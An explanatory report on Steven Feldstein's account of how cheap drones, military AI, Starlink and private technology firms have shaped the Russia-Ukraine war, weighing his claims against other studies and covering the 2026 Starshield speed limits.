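# Steven Feldstein on AI and technology in the Russia-Ukraine war

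## Who is Steven Feldstein, and how does he explain Ukraine's resistance?

Steven Feldstein is an American foreign policy scholar who first studied how governments use technology against their own citizens and more recently how they use it against one another. He directs the Democracy, Conflict, and Governance Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he has written about the drones, AI software, satellite internet and private companies that have shaped the war. His central claim is that Ukraine could hold off a much larger army because a weaker country could now buy and adapt technology that great powers once kept to themselves.

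### Career and works

Feldstein came to the subject from government. His Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Steve Feldstein*, lists jobs as counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, director of policy at the US Agency for International Development, and deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's bureau for democracy, human rights and labor. He covered Africa in the State Department post, which he held from 2014 until the first Trump administration began in 2017. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Steve Feldstein on Bytes, Bullets, Blood and Borders*, he recalled watching security forces suppress dissent and governments try to steal elections, increasingly with digital tools. That experience led to *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), which won the 2023 Grawemeyer Award for Ideas Improving World Order.

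Feldstein came to study war gradually. He had become interested in how states use technology to gain ground on rivals, and he found that he could not separate competition over chips and cloud computing from the making of drones and military AI. He admits that when Russia invaded, he expected Ukraine to hold out for "two or three weeks" at best, after which Russia would install a puppet government. Ukraine's survival surprised him, and he calls the war the "signal moment" that made him think hard about what his book should argue. He concluded that he had underrated technology only after seeing the result. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it does little to test it.

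Six works, in order, carry most of what he has said about the war:

- December 2022: Feldstein (2022), in *Disentangling The Digital Battlefield*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, argued that new technology had helped Ukraine offset Russia's conventional advantage, especially by drawing in ordinary citizens.
- September 2023: an essay in *The Atlantic*.
- January 2024: an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.
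- December 2025: Feldstein and Ford (2025), in *The Digital in War*, introduced a Carnegie collection that Feldstein edited with Matthew Ford of the Swedish Defence University. Other scholars wrote its eight articles, and they do not always agree with the editors.
- January 2026: Bateman and Feldstein (2026), in *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, a podcast hosted by his Carnegie colleague Jon Bateman. An edited text followed two weeks later, Bateman and Feldstein's *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?* (2026).
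- July and September 2026: the book *Bytes and Bullets*, which went on sale in Britain on 16 July and in the United States on 8 September.

*Bytes and Bullets* appears under several subtitles. Hachette Australia's page gives the British and Australian one, *Global Rivalries, Private Tech and the Future of Modern Warfare*. The American subtitle ends with *the New Shape of Modern Warfare*, and some early listings have "Big Tech" instead of "Private Tech".

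### The open innovation argument

Feldstein begins his explanation of Ukraine's resistance with the Cold War. He told Hendrix that the United States then ran a closed system of innovation. The government paid for most research and development, and many inventions came from laboratories it owned or supported. These inventions went into weapons and government computing systems. Companies did not sell them abroad, and people outside the country mostly could not use them.

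That began to change at different times for different technologies, but Feldstein dates the main change to after 1989. He uses "open innovation" to describe the American practice that followed, of letting advanced technology be commercialised and shared across borders. *The West has become its own worst enemy* (2026), The Spectator Australia's review of the book, sets out this part of the thesis most fully. Satellite navigation, integrated circuits and the forerunner of the internet all began as technologies for nuclear war and then passed into commercial use. The policy tied more countries to an American-led order, but it also equipped the states and insurgents who opposed that order.

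Globalisation then spread manufacturing over many countries. A drone or missile came to contain parts from many suppliers, few of whom could know where a given part would end up. Feldstein described this trade to Bateman as "muddy, opaque, integrated".

A weaker state can then skip most of the research by buying a consumer drone, taking software from a public repository and having its engineers adapt both. Feldstein and Ford call the results "good enough" systems. These are lethal and also attritable, which means an army expects to lose many of them and can afford to. A drone that costs a few thousand dollars can disable a tank worth a million. Feldstein and Ford's main example is the defeat of Russia's Black Sea Fleet by sea drones that Ukrainians built at home from cheap materials. Starlink, the satellite internet service, is another commercial product put to military use.

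Feldstein acknowledges that both armies could draw on this supply. When Bateman asked where Ukraine gets its drone parts, he said he did not completely know, and that the Ukrainians might not want the answer to get out. Anecdotal evidence pointed to Chinese consumer drones in the early stages, especially from DJI, which dominates the consumer market. Ukrainian makers used these as prototypes and learned to produce some of the parts themselves. Feldstein has studied the Russian side more closely. He said many of the microchips in Russian cruise missiles and drones come from Western manufacturers, and are often ordinary consumer chips of the kind used in refrigerators. Chinese purchasers may buy them in bulk, and the chips then pass through third parties and transshipment networks before ending up in Russian weapons, so there is no single point at which a government could stop them.

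Feldstein and Ford find that drones also helped both sides in Myanmar. Rebels from the Karenni Nationalities Defense Force built a drone force from 3D-printed frames, old Chinese agricultural drones and scavenged components. They did real damage with it, but the ruling junta then imported specialised drones from China and Russia, added drone training to its regular military structure, and kept its superiority in the air. Feldstein and Ford conclude that "no innovation remains the exclusive property of one side for long". The case can also be read as less encouraging for the weaker side, because the richer side bought better drones once it had seen the idea work.

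### Can governments still keep technology from their rivals?

Feldstein uses this history to argue against relying on technology denial, the attempt to preserve an advantage by keeping key inventions out of rivals' hands. He thinks technological diffusion, the spread of inventions, parts and know-how to others, including rivals, cannot be halted. The book summary that King's College London published for a talk he gave there describes American policy as "tech containment" and calls diffusion "exceedingly difficult to curb". On this view, it is already too late to curtail China's growing capabilities, and middle powers such as Iran, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates are following. Iran is a difficult case for supporters of sanctions because its military innovation grew out of decades of sanctions "rather than in spite of them", according to New Books Network's *Steve Feldstein, "Bytes and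 Bullets"*, a summary of another interview.

The American publisher of *Bytes and Bullets* states the claim more strongly than the British one. According to the American description, on Target's page for the book, research and expertise are flowing abroad, and the moment when a superpower could have prevented it has passed. The British description, on Hachette's page, says only that restrictions and sanctions are "no longer enough" to keep the international order stable. This milder claim is easier to defend, because a control that fails to keep chips out of Russia may still delay them or raise their price, and both matter in a long war. Feldstein's own description of diffusion is consistent with this. He told Bateman that fast followers always catch up and that "there's no way to stop that", but also that an inventor has an advantage for a while before it erodes. If that period is valuable,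 so is a policy that lengthens it. Feldstein's preferred answer is to keep finding new advantages, and he worries that the United States is hollowing out the basic research it would need to do so.

The Cold War record supports Feldstein's main point but slightly weakens his chronology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Although conditions for cooperation were highly favourable, members quarrelled and broke the rules. In the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The study also discusses Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, which responded to American controls by developing its own technology and widening its range of products, and arguably came back stronger. If controls leaked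 even under CoCom, they will presumably leak more now that private firms hold so much of the technology. But because the earlier controls also leaked, 1989 looks like a less clean break than Feldstein's argument suggests.

### Reception of the book

Reviews of *Bytes and Bullets* have been favorable. The Spectator Australia's reviewer found it timely and ambitious, admired its tables and said that it "reads like a thriller". The Irish Times (2026) called it "meticulously researched and deeply disturbing" in the headline of its review. Kirkus Reviews (2026) was less enthusiastic, recommending it "for policy wonks", but said its scenarios "ought to frighten just about everyone". The advance praise should carry less weight, since one of the endorsements comes from Ford, Feldstein's co-editor.

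Neither the Spectator nor the Kirkus reviewer examines Feldstein's causal argument closely. The Spectator review treats open innovation as a blunder, and opens with the drone that killed three American soldiers at the Tower 22 base in January 2024. Yet Feldstein also uses that policy to explain how Ukraine survived an invasion. If he is right that the policy had both effects, it is far from obvious that it did more harm than good.

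### Does open innovation explain Ukraine's survival?

If Russia bought from the same markets, access to them cannot by itself explain why Ukraine did so much better than expected. The best reply on Feldstein's behalf is that open innovation only has to narrow the gap between the two countries, and it can do so because a country short of expensive weapons gains more from cheap substitutes than one that already has the expensive ones. The theory would then predict a long war with heavy losses that the stronger side cannot finish, which is a fair description of this one, but it would not predict a Ukrainian victory.

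Nate Allen, a contributor to the Carnegie collection, reaches a similar conclusion in examining why digital technology has not produced decisive victories. In *Digital Technology, Strategic Adaptation, and the Outcomes of Twenty-First Century Armed Conflict*, Allen (2025) argues that most of this technology comes from private firms and is open to everyone, so each advance prompts an adaptation that blunts it. Russia crippled Ukraine's satellite communications with a cyberattack at the start of the invasion, but Ukraine had a replacement within about a week. Russian troops navigate with a commercial mapping app and send drone footage to command posts over Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Allen thinks that Ukraine has gained more from digital technology than Russia has and absorbed it faster. But he also gives weight to Russia's advantages in manpower and munitions, and concludes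 that "bombs and brains, not ones and zeros, determine the victor". He offers the cycle of adaptation as one explanation for the stalemate, which seems suitably cautious because wars also reached stalemates before digital technology existed.

The evidence points towards institutions and industry as the explanation for Ukraine's faster start. *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how Ukraine moved from closed, state-run defence research to handing much of the work to private companies and civilian engineers. Officials had to change how the military buys things before it could make much use of the open market. A companion CSIS study, *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital*, finds that Russia and Ukraine both combine inherited Soviet industry with commercial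 technology but organise the two differently.

Russia and Ukraine differ even in how they use single components. Wiggins (2026), in the *InterAgency Journal*, describes drones that trail a fibre-optic cable so that jamming cannot cut off the pilot. The cable unwinds from a spool with a hollow core. Russian technicians pack the core with explosives, even though the windings weaken the blast's fragments, while Ukrainian engineers use it for the drone's electronics. It is hard to say which choice is better, but the two sides built different weapons despite having access to the same technology.

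Feldstein acknowledges that Ukraine already had "a very strong industrial base." He told Bateman that it had produced tanks and other vehicles, and that the war forced Ukraine to retool factories for drones. David Petraeus, the retired American general and former CIA director, goes further. He thinks Ukraine will have the most important military industry in the free world, with software updates in under a week and hardware changes every few weeks, Fortune (2026) reported. Russia has factories too, and Feldstein calls it a "fast follower" that now does much the same with drones as Ukraine does. He describes the result as a battle of manufacturing as much as of tactics.

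Feldstein has more trouble explaining the opening weeks of the war, which he got wrong. Millions of cheap drones came only later. The Atlantic Council's *Game Changers or Little Change* (2023) describes how Ukrainian special forces with portable anti-tank weapons joined local reservists on off-road vehicles and struck Russian supply columns far behind the leading troops. Its explanation rests on preparation and flexibility, which depend little on consumer electronics. Russia's errors are also part of the explanation, since an assault that advances faster than its supplies can be protected is vulnerable to this kind of attack. Feldstein's 2022 essay does not discuss those errors. It does offer some early evidence, such as the volunteers at Voznesensk who messaged the positions of Russian tanks to Ukrainian gunners in March 2022, though he admits that the aggregate effect of such apps is difficult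 to assess. He says more about Western arms, writing that holding the West's attention was "crucial" to keeping them coming.

Other scholars disagree about how much credit technology should get. Cronin (2023), in *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation Are the Key to Ukraine’s Strategic Resilience*, made an argument close to Feldstein's three years before his book appeared. She calls rapid innovation by government and business together "a key reason for the country's survival", but also credits superior public will and the mobilisation of a whole society. Stephen Biddle, a military analyst, has long held that doctrine and tactics matter far more to the outcome of battles than technological advantage does, and an essay from the Hoover Institution applies his view to Ukraine's defence. Feldstein can accept part of this, since a consumer drone is of little use to an army that has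 not worked out what to do with it. He makes his firmest claim for technology about the later war, in which Ukraine has been short of experienced soldiers along a front of hundreds of miles and has used drones to fill the gaps. He told Bateman that without them "the battle would look very different".

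## How have drones and AI changed the fighting?

Most of the drones that fill the gaps in Ukraine's lines are small and cheap, and soldiers fly them by remote control. Feldstein distinguishes these from two larger kinds with different uses.

### Three kinds of drone

The small front-line drone is usually a quadcopter, a four-rotor aircraft like the ones hobbyists buy. Its pilot sees through its camera, so soldiers call it a first-person-view or FPV drone. Feldstein puts its price at about $400. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian crews swap the parts on a single frame to make a bomber, a scout, a radio relay or a drone that explodes on impact.

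Medium-range attack drones fly much further. Bateman had suggested two eras of drone warfare, first large American aircraft and then quadcopters, and Feldstein replied that the Pentagon also recognises a category in between. His main example is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes. Russia builds its own version, the Geran, and launches it at Ukrainian cities almost every night. He puts the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 in the same group, although it fires missiles and returns to base. The category therefore depends more on size and range than on how an army uses the aircraft.

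Large drones such as the American Predator and Reaper fly high, stay up for many hours and fire missiles. Feldstein does not describe a specific role for them in Ukraine. *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) reports that Iran shot down two dozen Reapers worth more than $700 million in the war that began in February 2026. Such losses probably explain why these drones matter less over a front where both armies have air defences.

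Drones also move on the ground. Feldstein has followed the use of wheeled vehicles that carry supplies forward and bring wounded soldiers back, so rescuers don't have to cross open ground under attack. In December 2024, according to CSIS, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. Human operators controlled all the machines remotely.

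### How many drones, and how many casualties?

Feldstein told Bateman that Ukraine had made 2 million drones "last year" and would make around 4.5 million "this year", almost certainly meaning 2024 and 2025. Carnegie released the podcast in January 2026, but Feldstein also said in it that the Sudanese army had retaken Khartoum "earlier this year", which happened in 2025. CSIS also reports that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024.

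The larger number was a forecast and may have been too high. In his May 2026 article on Iran, Feldstein wrote that Ukraine produced 3 million drones in 2025 and planned to produce more than 7 million in 2026. He does not explain why the two figures for 2025 differ. If the lower figure is right, output rose by half in 2025 instead of more than doubling. The 2026 figure is a plan, so it also deserves some caution.

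Bateman also quoted a figure from one of Feldstein's articles, that drones cause about 70% of casualties in the war. The figure goes back at least to March 2025, when *A Thousand Snipers in the Sky*, published in The New York Times, attributed it to Roman Kostenko, who chairs the defence and intelligence committee in Ukraine's parliament. It covers both Russian and Ukrainian casualties, and a Ukrainian politician can only estimate the Russian ones.

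Later estimates vary. *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, puts small drones' share of casualties at "up to" 70%, and only in some parts of the front. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's website, gave 70–80%, and in 2026 the Kyiv Independent gave around 80%. Drones probably now cause most of the casualties in much of the fighting, but Feldstein's 70% figure is a rough estimate. That figure also doesn't measure how much drones changed the outcome, since artillery would presumably have caused some of the same casualties if there had been fewer drones.

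### Cheap weapons against expensive ones

Feldstein told Bateman that a medium-range attack drone costs $20,000 or $30,000, while the missile used to shoot it down costs $500,000 or $1 million. The defender therefore spends about 17 to 50 times as much as the attacker. "You just can't sustain that," Feldstein said. His May 2026 article gives a wider range for the Shahed, $20,000 to $50,000, and puts the Patriot interceptor at about $3.7 million. Crews normally fire two, so the defender spends about 148 to 370 times as much as the attacker.

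These cost ratios matter because Russia launches so many drones. CSIS (2025) found that Russian launches of Shaheds rose from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025. At the prices Feldstein gave Bateman, 1,000 drones cost $20 million to $30 million, and firing one missile at each would cost $500 million to $1 billion. CSIS says Ukraine increasingly relies on electronic warfare, which makes the drones less accurate without shooting them down. By March 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky was visiting Gulf states, and Feldstein thinks a core part of his message was that Ukrainian counter-drone weapons could protect them at a fraction of the usual cost.

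So the ratio applies to only one, expensive way of defending. It also doesn't count the value of what the drone would have hit. A $1 million missile that saves a power station is worth the money, provided there is another missile for the next night.

In that example the richer country uses the cheap weapon, but Feldstein and Ford's "good enough" systems more often serve the weaker side, as in the Black Sea. Ukraine used sea drones there, which are small uncrewed boats that carry explosives into the side of a ship. Anti-ship missiles also helped Ukraine defeat the Russian fleet, sinking its flagship, the Moskva, in April 2022.

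In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four bomber bases deep inside Russia with small FPV drones. Its agents smuggled the drones into the country and launched them from hidden compartments in cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

Accounts of the damage differ. CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* cites Zelensky's claim that 117 drones knocked out over 30% of the bombers Russia uses against Ukrainian cities. The Soufan Center's *Is Ukraine’s Drone Attack a Turning Point in the War?* (2025) gives the toll as five bases, 41 aircraft and $7 billion in losses. CEPA, a Washington research institute, cites open-source estimates of at least 22 aircraft destroyed or damaged, which is the safest figure to use. Even 22 aircraft is a remarkable result for such cheap drones, but the operation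 also took 18 months of secret preparation, and Ukraine cannot count on surprising Russia the same way again.

Drone methods have spread in different ways. Feldstein and Ford write that the rebels in Myanmar who built drones from scavenged parts had no trained pilots and relied on young volunteers who had learned on Discord, Telegram and YouTube. Myanmar now ranks third in the world for drone events, behind Ukraine and Russia.

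In Sudan's civil war, foreign governments supplied ready-made military drones. Feldstein told Bateman that drones from Egypt and Türkiye helped the army retake Khartoum, and that the United Arab Emirates then sent Chinese Wing Loong II drones to the rival Rapid Support Forces, which used them in capturing the city of El Fasher. The Rapid Support Forces could also strike Port Sudan, more than 1,000 kilometres from any territory they held. Sudan fits the "good enough" argument poorly, because each side depended more on a wealthy patron than on its own ingenuity.

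### Why the front hardly moves

Feldstein attributes the stalemate partly to Ukraine's use of drones in place of scarce soldiers, which he says some experts call a "drone wall". CSIS quotes a Russian who surrendered as saying of the battlefield, "I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier". But according to an analysis from the Hudson Institute, another Washington research centre, unmanned systems "do not replace soldiers" but let a smaller army produce more combat power. This is the better description, because people still have to fly the drones, repair them and hold the ground.

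An army traditionally breaks through a defended line by gathering tanks, infantry and artillery in one place and attacking with all of them together. Feldstein explains that drones now watch nearly everything, so the other side sees the force gathering and hits it first. The United States had advised Ukraine to try this kind of attack, and it failed. Feldstein now considers such a breakthrough "almost an impossibility" where both sides can see most of the battlefield. He pointed out that Russia circled one city in Donetsk for 14 months before taking it. The pattern seems to have continued in 2026, when a Ukrainian drone operator, who is not a neutral source, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had achieved "literally nothing" in its spring offensive.

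Each side then loses its advantage as the other copies it, as in Allen's cycle of adaptation. Allen compares digital technology to fuel or electricity, which don't win the war for any modern army because all of them need it. He finds the same cycle in Nigeria, where Boko Haram insurgents planned attacks by mobile phone. In 2013 the government shut down mobile networks in the worst-affected states for three months, and attacks fell. The insurgents switched to satellite phones and face-to-face meetings, and moved their headquarters into a forest. They survived, but they have not seriously threatened the state since.

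Allen's choice of cases weakens his argument. Ukraine, Nigeria and Somalia are all long wars without a winner, so they cannot show whether digital technology tends to produce stalemate or is just used in wars that were already heading toward one. Azerbaijan used drones to help defeat Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in six weeks in 2020. That war fits Allen's theory if Armenia had no time to adapt, but then speed matters at least as much as access.

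CSIS found that an enemy can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes its onboard AI software much slower to imitate. If that lasts, the next advantage may take longer to wear off than one would expect from Feldstein's and Allen's accounts.

Bateman asked whether drones were therefore a defensive weapon, and perhaps a welcome one, since they seem to make conquest harder. Feldstein did not fully agree, because the stalemate he describes requires two evenly matched armies with similar numbers of drones, and he thinks most wars are not like that. He said Israel used drones and AI targeting in Gaza for "an offensive slaughter". A strong army that risks fewer of its own soldiers is also more willing to attack.

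His other reason is historical: gunpowder briefly made old fortifications obsolete, until builders designed stone forts that could withstand it. He expects similar reversals between drones and counter-measures, and says autonomy might eventually favour the attacker. Fried (2025) similarly argues in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that counter-drone measures are improving too fast to assume aerial drones will stay dominant.

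Feldstein's preferred policy is hard to reconcile with his account of Ukraine. He wants governments to put as much as possible into countering drones, because that would make drones less destructive. Bateman replied that better jamming might have disabled Ukraine's drones and let Russia overrun the country. Feldstein did not answer this directly. Protecting civilians from Shaheds is clearly good, but by his own reasoning, stopping small drones at the front would help whichever army has more soldiers.

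### How much of this is AI?

Few of the drones used AI when Feldstein spoke to Bateman. He estimated that about 10,000 of some 2.4 million drones in use the year before, or about 0.4%, were AI-enabled, meaning that software helped find, follow or reach a target. He gave no source, but the 10,000 probably comes from a Ukrainian purchase. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. If so, the figure counts drones ordered, not drones in use, and would leave out any that units upgraded themselves.

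The most common use was target lock, which Feldstein calls "pixel lock". A human operator picks out a vehicle or building on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Feldstein said that cheap versions, at around $100, do not work very well. A good one costs somewhat over $500, which brings the total for a $400 drone to about $1,000. He thought the improvement was not worth the price in most cases.

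Whether he was right depends on how often an ordinary drone hits. CSIS reports that AI-assisted navigation, which includes the final approach, raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Kirichenko reports a smaller improvement in accuracy, from 30–50% to around 80%. Combining those rates with Feldstein's prices gives a rough cost per successful strike.

| Source of hit rates | Ordinary drone ($400) | Drone with AI guidance ($1,000) |
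|---|---|---|
| CSIS | $2,000–4,000 | $1,250–1,430 |
| Kirichenko | $800–1,330 | about $1,250 |

The upgrade clearly pays for itself at the CSIS rates, but at Kirichenko's it roughly breaks even or loses money. CSIS relied partly on interviews with manufacturers, who have an interest in high numbers. CSIS also found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in between 30 minutes and a day. That short training time may be worth more than a few hundred dollars a drone to an army that cannot find enough experienced people.

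Full autonomy is a much larger step, because the drone would have to search for, choose and attack a target without a person deciding. Feldstein agreed with Bateman that this had not arrived, and called the use of AI in drones "pretty limited" and "rudimentary". He blamed cost, and mentioned that an enemy can make target lock follow the wrong object. Mistakes are another obstacle. An analyst told GZERO Media about recognition software that classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the episode helped persuade the Ukrainians to leave the final decision to a human, more for safety than for ethics.

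Feldstein's view of military AI has changed quickly. Feldstein (2023), in *The Consequences of Generative AI for Democracy, Governance and War*, an article for the journal Survival, described it as a subject with enormous potential and "few hard facts". By May 2026, he was writing that Russia and Ukraine had made AI systems pillars of their military strategy. AI can be central to their strategy even if few of their drones use it, because armies also use AI to go through drone footage and intercepted messages.

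Feldstein updated his estimate of AI's role in drones around June 2026, in a panel discussion recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. He said drones and AI had overlapped very little until the last couple of years, but the overlap was now growing fast in Ukraine and Russia. He said one Ukrainian operator might control five or even ten drones at once, but he still knew of no true swarm, in which the drones coordinate among themselves.

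Reporters had already found more use of autonomy than "pretty limited" might suggest. A New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes drones with new autonomous features being used in combat every day in 2025, along a front of roughly 800 miles. In one attack on a warehouse, human-piloted drones missed, and then a drone called the Bumblebee held its course towards the building by itself and exploded against an outer wall. Daily use could still involve only a small share of millions of drones, so Feldstein's percentage may have been fair even as "pretty limited" was becoming dated.

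The most serious case came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Operators sent the drone towards the station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected a target on the final stretch. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there. Much of this account came from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

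Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the drone "fully autonomous", which is stronger than the details support, since people chose the place and the software chose only what to hit there. That is still more autonomy than target lock. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, put the Times article on the record of a hearing at which Feldstein testified, according to its page for *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

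"Pretty limited" is therefore out of date as a general description in late 2026. Software that guides a drone over the last part of its flight has become a normal part of the fighting, and Russia has tried software that selects targets. Feldstein's caution still holds for swarms and for drones that find and attack targets entirely on their own. The share of all drones that now carry AI is much less clear, because his 0.4% figure is for 2024.

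### Does hitting more targets win a war?

Most of the case for AI in drones rests on hit rates. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) distrust that measure of success and argue in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, their paper in the Carnegie collection, that Western armies have come to confuse efficiency with efficacy. An army is efficient when it finds and strikes targets with little time and labour, and effective when the strikes achieve its aims in the war. They illustrate the difference with a Swiss watch that keeps time to a fraction of a second but is three hours slow.

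They support this with a long record of disappointing results. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered sensors through the jungles of Laos and fed the data to computers, but the enemy learned to fool them. Guided weapons made up 8% of American fire in the Gulf War of 1991 and 68% in Iraq in 2003, yet years of precise strikes in Afghanistan did not stop the Taliban from retaking the country. They regard targeting in Ukraine as an "adjunct", useful to the army but unlikely by itself to defeat a Russian force that relies on mass. They ask why Russian defences have not collapsed if the model works as its supporters expect.

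Their criticism applies better to long-range bombardment than to front-line drones. At the front, Ukraine mainly wants to stop Russian troops from advancing, and a drone that destroys an advancing vehicle does that. In long-range bombardment, the attacker hopes that enough damage will break the other country's industry or will. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde note that strategic bombing could not have defeated Germany in the Second World War without the ground campaign. Russia's Shahed campaign looks like a current example, since Ukraine was still fighting well over a year after Russia stepped it up.

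## How much power do private technology companies have in the war?

Ukraine's army uses Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to coordinate its troops and fly some of its most important drones. Feldstein has written more about Starlink than about any other company's product in the war. In 2023 he worried that Musk alone could decide where and when Starlink worked. He was right that Ukraine depended on a service it could not control, but by late 2026 it was the White House that had reportedly used that dependence against Ukraine. The short-term remedies Feldstein considered in 2023 would not have prevented this.

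### Why Starlink was hard to match

Starlink's satellites fly in low Earth orbit at nearly 17,000 miles per hour and circle the planet in about 90 minutes. A terminal on the ground can reach each one only briefly, so another has to take over before the first passes out of sight. Feldstein (2024) explained in *Why Catching Up to Starlink Is a Priority for Beijing* that a good service therefore needs thousands of satellites.

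SpaceX could launch so many satellites because it builds its own rockets. In Marketplace's *How Musk’s Starlink became a security liability for the U.S* (2023), an interview about his new article for The Atlantic, Feldstein said the company was launching hundreds of satellites a month, and that each batch improved the connection and widened its lead. He also credited its software, which had taken a lot of trial and error to develop. When the interviewer found it hard to believe that no government could build or fund a rival, Feldstein replied that there was no technological barrier, but that it would be slow and expensive. Amazon had recently scrapped the launch of its first two satellites because of rocket problems, and SpaceX had launched several hundred in the meantime.

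### Musk's discretion

Feldstein called Musk's discretion over Starlink "untenable". His main example, from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, is Ukraine's plan to attack the Russian fleet in Crimea with six sea drones guided over Starlink. Musk had decided not to enable coverage along the Crimean coast, and he refused to turn it on when Ukrainian officials sent him frantic calls and texts, so Ukraine abandoned the attack. Musk had refused to extend the service, not cut off coverage that already worked, but a private citizen had still decided whether a country at war could carry out a naval attack.

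Musk also had his own interests to protect. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security pointed out in *Elon Musk’s Control of Starlink Gives Him Unchecked Power over Elected Governments* (Davis, 2023) that, at a minimum, he did not want Russia to shoot down his satellites. His car company Tesla has a giant factory in China, and he has said the Chinese government pressed him to keep Starlink away from its citizens. Feldstein saw this as a result of the commercialisation that followed the Cold War. A company with many clients can tell the US government that its interests lie elsewhere.

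### Four remedies

Feldstein considered four ways to reduce this dependence. He thought contracts were the most straightforward way to make the service more reliable in the short term, and the Pentagon signed one with SpaceX in June 2023 that reportedly gave American officials more say. But he did not expect contracts to solve the problem as long as Musk was in charge.

If a contract failed, the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Feldstein said governments invoke it often and the process is relatively simple. He said many people thought it could work in the long term, but that it would be an extra step when the Pentagon had just begun to negotiate contracts.

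Feldstein was more sceptical of nationalisation, which he called "a very messy route forward". The federal takeover of airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was a precedent, but governments usually take such steps after a crisis, and he was not sure this was one. He also doubted that a state-run Starlink would be as inventive. He described Musk as "an unreliable actor" but also "tremendously creative", and wanted to keep that creativity.

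His preferred long-term answer was more competition, hence the title of the Atlantic article, "The Answer to Starlink Is More Starlinks". The government could fund rivals and make sure they had rockets other than SpaceX's to launch on. This would avoid relying on any one person, but it would take years, for the reasons he had given about Starlink's lead.

Feldstein designed these remedies for the United States. He wanted competitors because they would give "greater options for the U.S. military". A contract that gave Washington more control would help Ukraine only while Washington wanted Ukraine to have the service. It was fair to assume in 2023 that Washington would want this, but by 2026 that assumption was no longer safe.

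### SpaceX's restrictions on Russian drones in early 2026

Russian forces were using Starlink too. Feldstein, citing The Wall Street Journal, said in 2024 that Moscow had smuggled in thousands of terminals. In late 2025 a special Russian drone unit called Rubikon began using video sent over Starlink to hit moving vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). That road is the Ukrainian army's main supply route in the western Donbas.

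In early 2026 SpaceX restricted unregistered terminals. It also disconnected terminals moving above a set speed, which would cut off one mounted on a drone in flight. Ukraine's terminals kept working because they had access to the protocols of Starshield, SpaceX's service for government and military customers. It is unclear how many Russian strikes the restrictions prevented.

SpaceX acted responsibly here, since it made Starlink less useful to the invader while sparing the country under attack. But the episode also shows the dependence Feldstein had warned about. Ukraine could not block the Russian terminals itself, and Russian drones were targeting vehicles on the highway before SpaceX acted. The solution also left Ukraine's fast drones relying on Starshield, which the US government controls more closely than ordinary Starlink.

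### The Starshield limits of October and November 2026

On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's military command reported that drones using Starshield were losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour. According to Meduza, the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, then rose again a day later.

Cook (2026) reported in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could now fly at only half their usual speed. The limit was especially serious for interceptors, the drones that Ukrainian pilots crash into incoming attack drones. One Russian attack drone, the jet-powered Geran-5, can reach 600 kilometres per hour. Ukraine also uses Starshield to strike depots and command centres up to 125 miles from the front.

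Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and he blamed those attacks for high energy prices ahead of the November midterm elections. A senior US official replied that "no such request was ever made by the president", but this denial covers only Trump, and the White House did not answer questions about other officials. Musk wrote that the government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits are for the military or the president to decide. Ukrainian officials who called Washington for an explanation also heard that it was a White House decision. The American and Western sources are anonymous, but together these accounts make it likely that the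 government gave the order.

Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that full service had returned, with stable connections at speeds above 400 kilometres per hour. Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, report that commanders had lost drones and had missions disrupted over more than a week. But by 12 November, Ukraine was reporting new limits, according to SatNews' *Ukraine Reports Renewed Starshield Velocity Restrictions on Military Drones* (2026).

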